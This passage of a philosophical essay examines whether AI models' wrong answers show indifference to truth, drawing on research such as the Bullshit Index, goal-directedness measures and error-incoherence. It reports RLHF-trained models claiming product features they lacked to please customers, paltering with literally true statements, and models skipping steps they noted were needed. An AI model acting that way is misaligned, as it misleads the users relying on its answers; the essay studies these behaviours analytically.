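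Fisher doesn't require the output to be true or the sources to be good. A person who repeats a newspaper's mistake isn't bullshitting, and neither is a model that relies on a poor source. Suppose System B looks up every drug in a database that has no entry for the one it gets wrong, and answers "safe" by default when it finds nothing. On Fisher's account, it bullshits only on the 2% of questions about that drug. If the database instead had a wrong entry for that drug, System B would never bullshit, though it would still score 98%.

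Her definition may still be too strict, because it requires speakers to assess a statement before making it. Most people who say that Paris is the capital of France don't stop to assess it, yet what they say depends on what they have learned. Fisher's question about whether information constrains the output fits this case better than her definition does.

Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes defining bullshit by the quality of the output rather than the process that produces it. On his definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. In one of his two cases, ChatGPT is asked for five recent articles on a theory of truth and lists five that don't exist. In the other, Claude is asked to review a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Wyatt counts only the first output as bullshit, whereas Hicks,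 Humphries and Slater are committed to counting both. He takes up a criticism by Gunkel and Coghlan, who argue that models trained for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

This definition suits a user who wants to know whether an answer is any good, but it is closer to local success than to local commitment. By this definition, a careful pharmacist's honest mistake would be bullshit if it didn't help the patient at all, while a coin toss that happened to give the right answer would not be. Wyatt accepts that the process that led to an output raises separate questions, and local commitment is one of them.

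Wyatt also defines the activity of bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Whether System B meets this definition depends on how we describe its process, and the definition doesn't determine which description to use. If the process is answering questions about drugs, System B fails only 2% of the time, so it isn't bullshitting. But it fails every time on the troublesome drug, so it is bullshitting if the process is answering questions about that drug.

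### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure indifference directly. They compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. To estimate the belief, they put the point to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to the relevant answer. This yields a number *p* between 0 and 1. To identify the claim, they have another language model read the assistant's reply and classify what it asserts, with *y* = 1 for a claim that something is true and *y* = 0 for a claim that it is false. The Bullshit Index is then

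BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim, μ₁ is the average belief for the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the first and last are true and the middle two false, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs. If it claims that only the last two are true, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. In this last case the model is lying, and Frankfurt's liar isn't indifferent to the truth, so the index is low for both the liar and the sincere speaker, and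 only the sign of r distinguishes them.

The main experiment used two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with and without RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. It drew on a dataset called Marketplace, which has 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer can see only the prices. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each scenario by changing what the assistant's private notes contained about the cheapest product. In one version the product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked it, and in the third the notes didn't cover it. The results for Llama-3-8b were as follows:

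| The assistant's notes on the feature | Replies claiming the product has it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). A separate measure of how strongly the assistant's claims depended on its notes fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

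The first row of the table supports Frankfurt's point about accuracy. A test using only products that had the feature would show that RLHF raised the assistant's accuracy from 87.5% to 97.8%, close to the scores of Systems A and B. But the assistant also claimed the feature for about two-thirds of the products that lacked it, so its many true answers are not evidence of concern for the truth.

Checking whether every statement is true could still miss some misleading replies. Liang and colleagues also looked for paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. They report that paltering rose by 57.8% on Marketplace after RLHF. This figure is less firm than those in the table, because people often disagreed about which replies contained the kinds of bullshit under study.

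The index itself should also be treated with caution. Its estimate of belief is another output of the model, so strictly speaking it compares the model's answers to two kinds of question. It also depends on which statements are included. Liang and colleagues report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but only for scenarios with unfavourable facts, where a model's beliefs may vary too little for a correlation to be informative. The correlations printed beside these indices are −0.48 and −0.13, which would give 0.52 and 0.87 by the formula, so some of these figures must be wrong. The models are also old now, and the main experiment used only one kind of RLHF.

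### From many statements to one

A correlation is a property of a set of statements, not of a single statement, so a high or low index can't by itself show whether a model was indifferent when it made a particular claim.

A system can have a low index and still give indifferent answers. Suppose that half of all drug combinations are safe, and that Systems A and B are always certain and correct in their beliefs about them. System A's answer contradicts its belief at random 2% of the time, and System B's does so whenever the troublesome drug comes up. If the errors fall equally on safe and unsafe combinations, the correlation is 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96, for both systems, and both have an index of 0.04. That is a very good result, but a patient who takes the troublesome drug would still get a wrong answer from System B. If the wrong answers came instead from false beliefs that the systems reported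 faithfully, both indices would be 0.

A high index can also mislead. A shopping assistant might always report its belief about phones and always assert the opposite of its belief about televisions. If it makes equal numbers of claims about each and its beliefs are similarly spread, the two halves cancel out, so the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. An index of 1 indicates complete indifference to the truth, although the assistant's belief determined every claim it made.

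DeVilling finds the same gap in calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But if it states every answer without expressing any doubt, each reply still misleads the user about how sure it is.

Liang and colleagues' experiment suggests a better way to examine a single claim, because it includes three versions of each scenario. If an assistant claims that a particular phone has 5G whether its notes confirm this, deny it or leave it out, then the claim did not depend on the notes. This is evidence of indifference in one case, regardless of how the assistant describes other phones.

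### Careless people

The main objection to requiring local commitment is that people would not meet the requirement. A pharmacist who has explained ibuprofen a thousand times may explain it again while thinking about lunch. If pursuing an objective required a separate effort each time, she would not be pursuing the objective of giving good advice at that moment. By the same standard, hardly anyone would pursue an objective continuously for several hours.

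One could reply that a lapse shows a lack of commitment only on the occasion when it happens. Wyatt quotes Michael Wreen, who distinguishes a person who smokes on one occasion from a person with a disposition to smoke, and draws the same distinction for bullshitters. The pharmacist could then lack local commitment at noon without losing her aim in life. This reply makes the view's consequences less severe, but it still treats much competent work as a series of lapses.

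A better answer is that local commitment can require an output to be *sensitive* to the objective without requiring it to succeed or involve conscious effort. An output is sensitive if the system would probably have produced a different one had the objective called for it, as long as the difference showed up in the information the system had. The pharmacist passes this test because she would have noticed and changed her advice if the customer had also been taking warfarin, a blood thinner that is risky to combine with ibuprofen. She still passes if she misreads a label in poor light, because her advice depends on what the label looks like to her, but she fails if she never looks at it. That seems right, since we can say that she wasn't trying on that occasion without denying that she generally does.

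The weaker requirement has to specify how outputs should depend on the truth. Fisher imagines a model that assesses its outputs and releases only the false ones. She doesn't think this model would be bullshitting, and compares what it does to lying. Its outputs depend on the truth, but it is not pursuing the truth. The same is true of System B if it gets every combination with the troublesome drug backwards. If it instead always answers "safe" without consulting anything, its answers about that drug don't depend on the truth. In both cases, it lacks local commitment on those questions.

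The requirement also has to exclude the guide who only wants to please. His stories partly depend on the truth, because a different history would have led to a different guidebook. To test whether he cares about the truth, we have to imagine the facts changing while the visitors' tastes stay the same. If he would keep telling the old story because they still liked it, he fails the test. The Marketplace scenarios allow a similar comparison, since the customer wants the feature whether or not the product has it.

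System A passes on every question because, whichever drugs a patient asks about, it has a 98% chance of answering "safe" if the combination is safe and only a 2% chance if it isn't. This verdict is more generous than the one suggested by comparing its errors to slips of the tongue, which was that System A lacks local commitment whenever it errs. The more generous verdict is about how System A handles a given input, while the other is about a particular slip, and the first is more useful to someone deciding whether to ask again.

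Sensitivity to the facts comes in degrees, and nobody has settled how much of it pursuit requires. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b was 75.7 percentage points more likely to claim a feature when the product had it than when the product lacked it. After RLHF, the difference was 29.9 points. This could mean that the facts had a modest effect in every scenario, or that they fully determined the answer in about 30% of scenarios and had no effect in the others. Finding out would require running each scenario many times and changing only whether the product has the feature. Even a claim about a single answer therefore needs evidence from other answers, though these can be answers to almost the same question.

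## The view that a standing policy or function covers every case

On the third view, a system's objective sets the standard for every output, even if the system doesn't meet it and nothing in the system consciously aims at it. A speed limit similarly applies to every car on a road, including the cars that break it. System B's answers about the troublesome drug still come under the objective of giving correct safety advice, and they are failures by that standard.

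Something has to make an objective apply to a machine, as a legislature makes a speed limit apply to drivers. Work on biology, belief and ethics suggests three things that could do this: a history that gave the system a function, a process that regulates its outputs, and a policy that the system would revise if the policy stopped serving the objective.

### Functions that a thing fails to perform

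A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, explains this by the heart's history, not by what it can do now. Roughly, a thing has what she calls a *proper function* if it meets one of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things that did a certain job, and it exists partly because they did it. Animals with hearts that pumped well left more offspring, which is why there are hearts today.
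- Something whose own function is to get the job done by making such things has made it. Millikan calls this a *derived* proper function. It covers tools, which people make to carry out their purposes.

A can opener that won't open a can still has the function of opening cans. A thing's function also doesn't depend on how often it succeeds. In a later paper, *Biofunctions*, Millikan says that proper functions don't correspond to averages or regularities. If System B has the function of giving correct advice, that isn't because it scored 98%, and a system that was right 60% of the time could have the same function.

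Millikan contrasts her account with Robert Cummins's, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of the whole that we want to explain. On his account, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that produces none hasn't malfunctioned. If System B answers "safe" by default whenever it has no information, the default can't give correct answers about a drug that is never safe, so on Cummins's account it can't have the function of giving them. On Millikan's account, a history can supply that function. But she accepts that her account also implies that an exact double of a person, formed by a chance collision of molecules, would have a heart with no function.

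Something can fail to perform its function without being defective. Millikan's example of a defect is a deaf ear. A healthy ear also hears nothing if no air carries sound to it, but it isn't defective. Similarly, System B might give wrong answers because its record for the drug is corrupt, which is a defect, or because the hospital's network blocks the database it needs. It fails to perform its function in both cases, but only the first is a malfunction in the ordinary sense.

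### What function a language model has

Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, applies Millikan's idea to language models. He argues that a model's sentences are true or false because its designers meant it to answer people's questions with true sentences. He compares it to a thermostat that displays the temperature and a printer that reports a low cartridge. Neither has intentions, but both state truths when they work as their makers intended. Wheeler is responding to the many writers who think a model's sentences are true or false only because people read something into them, as they might see a portrait in a cliff.

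By this reasoning, a thermostat with a broken sensor says something false when it displays 70°F in a freezing room. Systems A and B would have the same function because their makers wanted the same thing from them, and that function would cover every combination someone might ask about. The Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* objects that nothing in a chatbot's process checks whether its text is true, but a thermostat doesn't check whether its display is true either.

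Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more basic problem in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, even a chatbot's seemingly right answers aren't true, because they have no literal meaning. This matters less for Systems A and B, because a hospital can decide that "yes" on the screen means "safe", much as a town decides that a green light means "go".

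Others look for the function in a model's training instead of its designers' intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, start from neurons in the visual cortex, which have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for responding to edges. Such a neuron misrepresents the scene when it fires and there is no edge. The two argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback can also give a language model the kind of history that creates a function. On the reading in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), this method trains a model to match its outputs to the state of the world, and so could give it a function that concerns the world.

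*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, doubts that current models have the selection history this requires. It argues that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that a language model's selection history is connected to the world through human raters. He points out that this theory of function gained its credibility from its application to animals, which evolved to do things like feed and flee, and which die if they mistake poison for food, whatever other animals believe.

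Suppose that every pharmacist who rated System B's answers during training wrongly believed that the troublesome drug was safe with everything. They would have marked "safe" as correct each time. If the makers' intentions determine System B's function, it fails to perform that function whenever the drug comes up. But if its training determines its function, and the 2026 paper is right about what such training selects for, System B performs its function perfectly in these cases because it reports what the pharmacists believe. The two verdicts would differ less if the developers scored answers against what happened to patients. The paper argues that a system can understand things about the world without having internal states that are directed at it, and doesn't conclude that language models are incompetent.

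### How belief can aim at truth

Human beliefs show how an aim might apply even to cases shaped by other influences. In 1973, Bernard Williams introduced the claim that belief aims at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* illustrates it by noting that there is nothing wrong with imagining that snow is black, but there would be something wrong with believing it. On one common interpretation, truth is a norm that applies to every belief, including the many false ones.

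In his 2000 essay "The Aim of Belief", David Velleman offered a more mechanical account of how belief aims at truth. As Steglich-Petersen explains in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief* (2013), a person sometimes accepts a claim intending to get it right, but more often a mental mechanism has the function of regulating what the person accepts so that it tends to be true. A pharmacist's beliefs can therefore aim at truth even while she is thinking about lunch.

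Philosophers disagree about how strict this regulation has to be. On a weak reading, other influences can shape a belief as long as the truth also influences it. This fits Steglich-Petersen's observation that many genuine beliefs come from wishful thinking or deep-seated biases, which can have advantages such as a better self-image or faster decisions. But he thinks we would find it hard to call an attitude a belief if it didn't yield to sufficiently obvious evidence against it. A father may believe that his daughter sings better than she does. If he watched another child collect first prize and still said that his daughter had won, we would start to doubt that he believed it.

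On a strong reading, only considerations that bear on the truth can regulate a belief, which fits conscious deliberation better. If someone offers you a large reward for believing that it is sunny, you may wish you believed it, but the reward won't help you decide that it is. Nishi Shah calls this feature *transparency*, meaning that the question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is true. He argues that transparency creates a dilemma for anyone who says that belief literally aims at truth. The weak reading doesn't explain why deliberation excludes the reward, while the strong reading implies that wishful beliefs aren't beliefs.

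Shah and Velleman responded by combining a weak mechanism with a norm that a belief is correct only if it is true. Steglich-Petersen doubts that following a norm could make it psychologically impossible to believe something for money. He thinks the dilemma is spurious, because people can be guided solely by what they take to bear on the truth and still misjudge what does. His example is someone who takes a crucifix-shaped pattern on a piece of toast as evidence that God exists.

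The weak reading is more useful for machines. Under the strong reading, a chatbot that let politeness or length affect its answers at all would not be aiming at truth. System A may satisfy even the strong reading, since its errors come from chance rather than a competing consideration. If System B always answers "safe" about the troublesome drug, it fails the strong reading on those questions. Whether it satisfies the weak reading depends on how it would respond to obvious evidence that it was wrong. The weak reading is less demanding than requiring every answer to be sensitive to the facts, because System B could give an insensitive answer and still be open to correction later.

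David Owens objects that belief doesn't have a real aim, because people can weigh real aims against each other. Atkinson, in *Weighing Aims in Doxastic Deliberation*, gives the example of someone who wants to go to the gym and watch a film on the same evening, and cuts the gym short to fit both in. Nobody can weigh truth against money in this way when deciding what to believe. McHugh replies that other considerations can sometimes play a part. In his example, which Atkinson discusses, someone has strong but not compelling evidence that a friend has committed a terrible crime, and holds off believing it partly for the sake of the friendship. Atkinson finds this hard to reconcile with aiming at truth, and argues instead that deliberation weighs several truth-related aims against each other.

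Owens's objection applies to aims that people pursue intentionally. It is much weaker against functions, since a kidney, for example, doesn't weigh filtering blood against anything else. A defender of the third view can therefore accept the objection and still say that a machine's outputs are regulated for truth.

### A policy that allows for lapses

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Critics often object that someone who lived by this theory would be a poor friend, always calculating whether a visit would do enough good. In his 1984 essay "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality", Peter Railton answered with the *sophisticated consequentialist*, who is committed to living in the way that does the most good but doesn't aim at this in every decision. Railton also describes a tennis player who wins more often when he stops thinking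 about winning.

In another of Railton's examples, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife, Linda, who lives in another city and is feeling low. The fare would have done more good as a donation to charity, and Railton accepts that by consequentialist standards the trip may be wrong. But if Juan were cold enough to send the money instead, he might do less good over his whole life. Someone like Juan is a consequentialist despite such trips because he would try to change his dispositions if he came to think they weren't doing enough good.

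Railton was writing about people, but his condition suggests testing a machine by asking whether it would correct a failure once someone had pointed it out. Suppose a drug adviser saves time by treating every drug whose name ends in "-olol" as a beta-blocker, a type of heart medicine. This works for propranolol and atenolol but not for stanozolol, an anabolic steroid. If the adviser would make an exception for stanozolol after reading a correct entry about it, we can see the shortcut as part of a policy of giving correct advice. If it would keep applying the shortcut anyway, it is more accurately described as following a rule about names.

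We could apply the test to System B by giving it a reliable reference entry showing that the troublesome drug is dangerous with warfarin. If it changes its answer about warfarin and also uses the rest of the entry to correct its other answers about the drug, this is good evidence that its earlier mistakes fell under a policy of getting the answer right. If it changes only the answer about warfarin, it may just be repeating what it has read. If it still answers "safe", it fails the test, though we can't tell from the test alone whether it was unable to use the entry or had no tendency to.

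System A needs a different version of the test. If we showed it 20 of its mistakes and asked the same questions again, it would get 19 or 20 of them right even if it had learned nothing. We would have to check whether its overall error rate fell. It could pass, for example, by answering each question three times and taking the majority answer, which would make its errors much rarer.

A system can also appear to pass the test because it gives in to whoever corrects it. The tour guide who only wants to please will drop even a true story when his visitors frown. The test therefore needs a comparison case in which someone objects to a correct answer without good evidence. A system with a policy of being right should change its answer when shown the reference entry, but keep it when someone objects without evidence.

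The function and policy versions differ on systems that can't correct themselves. A deaf ear still has the function of hearing, even though it can't correct its deafness. Similarly, System B could have the function of giving correct advice even if no evidence would ever change its answers, but it would not have a policy of giving correct advice in Railton's sense.

### Whose objective it is

Suppose someone makes and sells a box that tosses a coin to determine whether two drugs are safe together, believing that the coin can detect the answer. The maker wants the box to give correct advice, so giving correct advice is plausibly its derived function, and each wrong answer is a failure of that function. But it would be odd to say that the box pursues correct advice. If a maker's intention were enough, almost every product would pursue its stated objective.

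Wheeler partly answers this, because he credits language models with competence only when their designers' intentions succeed. That rules out the coin, but it raises the question of how much success is necessary. If a good overall record is enough, we are again judging a system by its behaviour as a whole. If the design has to succeed on each kind of question, it hasn't succeeded for the troublesome drug, and we have no more reason to say that System B pursues the objective there than to say that the coin does.

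When something goes wrong, the designers' intention still gives a patient who followed System B's advice grounds to say that the product failed, rather than that she misused it. But their intention is a poor guide to what the system will do next, which depends more on what training has produced. That is a reason to look to training instead, as Cappelen and Dever do.

The same correction can also be hard to interpret. With a person, we ask what that person would do, but an AI system's developers may be the ones correcting its errors. Many deployed models can take account of a correction during a conversation but repeat the mistake in the next one, because their weights haven't changed. If System B's developers collect reports of its errors and retrain it every month, it will improve, but the policy of correcting errors belongs to the company. The retraining is therefore evidence that the company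 is pursuing the stated objective, but not that System B is. A hospital may be content with that, as it would be with a thermostat that an engineer recalibrates every year.

Looking to training raises another problem, because training may have selected for something other than the stated objective. What it selects for is partly an experimental question. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) studies this through experiments on small language models, in which researchers can observe the relevant quantities directly.

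The correction test can help here if the evidence is chosen carefully. Suppose new trial results show that the troublesome drug is dangerous, but most pharmacists and textbooks still describe it as safe. If System B's policy is to give correct advice, it should change its answer when it reads the results, provided it can understand them. If training instead gave it a policy of saying what pharmacists believe, it should keep answering "safe" until they change their minds.

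## Whether a wrong answer shows inability, chance or lack of pursuit

A student who gets a geometry problem wrong may not know how to solve it, may have made a slip, or may not have been trying. A teacher can often tell which by setting the steps one at a time to see whether the student can do them, or by setting the whole problem again to see whether the mistake recurs. The wrong answer can also be a clue. If it is the right answer to the question on a neighbour's paper, that suggests the student copied it. Researchers have tried versions of all these methods on AI systems.

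### What the system could have done

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. On this definition, a system that does badly because it can't do any better may still be fully goal-directed. Maximum entropy goal-directedness makes no such allowance. Their formula is

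GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random).

Here *actual* is the system's average score on a task, *random* is the average score of a policy that picks its actions at random, and *achievable* is the best average score that a policy with the same relevant capabilities could get. A result of 1 means the system made full use of its relevant capabilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative result means it did worse. A result above 1 would mean the researchers had misjudged its capabilities.

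Estimating the achievable score takes most of the work. Everitt and colleagues simulated a table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, so it needs several readings to get a good estimate.

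The researchers first had the model only measure the blocks and recorded the size of its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. The average height of its towers over 10,000 simulations is the achievable score. Suppose this score is 18 cm, towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and the model's own towers average 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

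Three other tasks worked the same way. In one, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. Another required it to build the towers as well, while random actions replaced 20% of its own and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last combined everything, including the measuring.

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since replaced by newer ones. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its readings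 were above 10 cm, so they must have been too high, and the towers it built were not the best available.

This looks more like lack of pursuit than inability, since the same models measured more carefully when they had nothing else to do. The longer conversation might instead have made them worse at everything. To check this, the researchers took the Gemini models through the steps one by one in a single conversation. They generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was sometimes an exception.

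Greater ability also didn't guarantee a higher goal-directedness score. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as they did when building was their only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly in isolation but no better than the other models in the full task.

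The method relies on two assumptions that could be false. The first is that the model understands how the steps fit together. If it doesn't, a low score may reflect poor planning rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always did understand, though in three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The second assumption is that a small task demands less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model doesn't use its full ability on the small tasks either, the researchers will underestimate what it can do and overestimate its goal-directedness.

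A low score also doesn't show what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking 20 careful measurements. Similarly, a pharmacist whose manager wants the queue to keep moving may check fewer labels, pursuing good advice less than fully because she is also trying to work quickly.

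### Applying the formula to the drug advisers

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so a random policy scores 0.5. If System A can't avoid its slips, its achievable score is 0.98 and it is fully goal-directed. If we count what it could achieve by answering three times and taking the majority, its achievable score rises to about 0.999 and its goal-directedness falls to 0.96.

System B's goal-directedness depends on whether it could have got the troublesome drug right. An examiner could test separately whether System B knows that the drug slows the breakdown of warfarin and whether it concludes from facts like that that a combination is risky. If it can do both but still answers "safe" to the full question, it could have answered correctly, so its achievable score is 1 and its goal-directedness is 0.48/0.5, or 0.96. If it knows nothing about the drug and could only guess, its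 achievable score is 0.99 and its goal-directedness is 0.98.

These overall scores are almost the same, although in one case the system has knowledge it fails to use and in the other it has none. The examiner can tell the two cases apart by scoring only the questions about that drug. A system that has the information but always answers wrongly gets −1. For a system without the information, the achievable and random scores are both 0.5, so the formula divides by zero and gives no result. That seems right, because a system without the relevant capability can't show whether it would use it.

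### Where the wrong moves lead

Arghal and colleagues studied the direction an agent moved when it made a mistake. At each step, the agent saw the whole grid as text and chose to move up, down, left or right. The researchers did this so that they wouldn't mistake poor memory or exploration for a failure to pursue the goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The share of efficient moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the most maze-like grids. One would expect a system of limited ability to make more mistakes on harder grids, as this agent did.

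The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same, and none made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. This suggests that its mistakes depended on how hard a grid was, not on incidental features of the layout. The evidence would be weaker against a failure like System B's, because the test looked for an overall shift between the original and altered grids. The effects of a weakness that made some altered grids harder for the agent and others easier could have cancelled out.

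Inability doesn't explain the agent's detours towards the useless key well. When the researchers made the puzzle harder by adding a door that the key opened, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Chance is a doubtful explanation too, because 75% of the inefficient moves went towards the key, though this is weaker evidence than it seems. Even random moves often reduce the distance to an object, and if the key lies away from the goal, most inefficient moves will go towards it.

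Another of their experiments is more informative because it let the agent choose between two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each, this gap could easily be chance. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always suppress this association. If so, the agent could have taken the route without the key but had a reason of sorts not to.

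### Mistakes that make sense on a wrong map

An agent that heads for the wrong square may be wrong about where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues' probes offer some evidence about this. Their better probe identified what was in a square about 70% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but was poor at finding walls.

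The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were inefficient on the real grid were efficient on the recovered map. These moves are consistent with an agent that pursues its goal but is wrong about the layout of the grid. In the most maze-like grids, where the agent made the most mistakes, the figure was only 37.4%.

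This supports the view that many of the mistakes were sincere, but doesn't establish it. Some wrong moves would match a wrong map by chance, since there are only four directions and often more than one is efficient. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the recovered map, which is odd if the agent was acting on that map. The researchers attribute this to having to pick a single square for the goal when the model's representation was blurred across several. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but that would be expected even if their explanation were wrong.

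They also tried altering the model's internal activity to change the agent's moves. Altering a single layer had no effect, and the moves changed only when all layers were altered at once. So the probes show that the model contains information about the grid, but it isn't yet clear that the agent uses it in the form the probes recover. Probes could still help with a case like System B. If its internal activity distinguished the safe combinations from the dangerous ones but its answers did not, that would be evidence against ignorance as the explanation.

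### How much of the error is chance

A teacher who sets the same problem again is doing roughly what Hägele and colleagues do to measure error-incoherence. Under squared error, this came to 0.98 for System A and 0 for System B, and the same calculation works for any yes-or-no question. If a system has a probability *p* of being wrong each time it answers the question, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and its total error is *p*, so its error-incoherence is

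*p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*.

For a set of questions, one divides the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

A coin's answers are pure chance, but with a *p* of 0.5 its error-incoherence is only 0.5, about half of System A's. This is because its average answer lies midway between right and wrong, and its distance from the right answer counts as bias. Under squared error, error-incoherence measures the share of a system's error that would disappear if one averaged a great many of its answers, rather than how random its behaviour is. Averaging would remove nearly all of System A's error, half of the coin's and none of System B's.

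For their main results, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the same idea based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes to things like being shut down. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

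The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model did or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take more reasoning, but the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question. The longer half of those attempts had more error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

Model size had no such steady effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same, as one would expect from System A and System B.

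For yes-or-no answers scored by squared error, error-incoherence falls from 0.98 to 0.5 when a system goes from 2% wrong to guessing. A rise in error-incoherence on harder questions of this kind is therefore a real result, although a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that the main finding is trivial because harder tasks naturally cause more random mistakes.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects more convincingly that the rise in scatter may come from the questions. A short argument may plausibly support only one answer, whereas a long one could support several. Longer attempts would then scatter more whichever model made them. Splitting the attempts at each question by length doesn't rule this out. The objection affects what we can infer about the models, but someone relying on the answers would still find more scatter among the longer attempts.

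### From consistent errors to a wrong objective

Hägele and colleagues interpret consistent error as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, which they call "systematic misalignment". System B would be a clear case under this interpretation.

RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a lack of propensity. His example comes from the paper itself, in which Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The smallest models reached a stage where they could no longer follow the correct path and stagnated, which reduced their variance. Their errors became more consistent because the models were less able, and nothing suggests that the models were aiming for a different point.

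One of the researchers replied that a propensity is only a tendency to behave in a certain way, which a lack of ability can cause, and asked whether RobertM meant something like intention. Defining propensity this broadly answers the objection, but it also removes most of the claim's content. If a model that gets stuck counts as pursuing the wrong objective, saying that a system consistently pursues the wrong objective adds nothing to saying that it is consistently wrong.

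Honest uncertainty causes a similar problem. Hägele and colleagues' main results on the science questions come from asking the frontier models for the probability that each option was correct, which let the models express doubt. Suppose that whenever anyone asked about the troublesome drug, System B reported a 50% chance that the combination was safe. Its answer would never vary, so all its error would be bias. A pharmacist who always says "I don't know" about that drug has the same pattern, but we wouldn't conclude that she was pursuing the wrong objective.

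RobertM also remarks that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as extremely coherent, and the researcher accepted this. If a hospital replaced System B with a program that answers "safe" to every input, the program's errors would be just as consistent.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. If System B's training data contained nothing about the troublesome drug, its error belongs to the first part. If the pharmacists who rated its answers in training all wrongly believed that the drug was safe, its error belongs to the second, because System B learned exactly what its training rewarded. Repeating the questions can't show which kind of error it is, since System B would give the same answers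 either way. The researchers believe that their own tasks had little error of the second kind.

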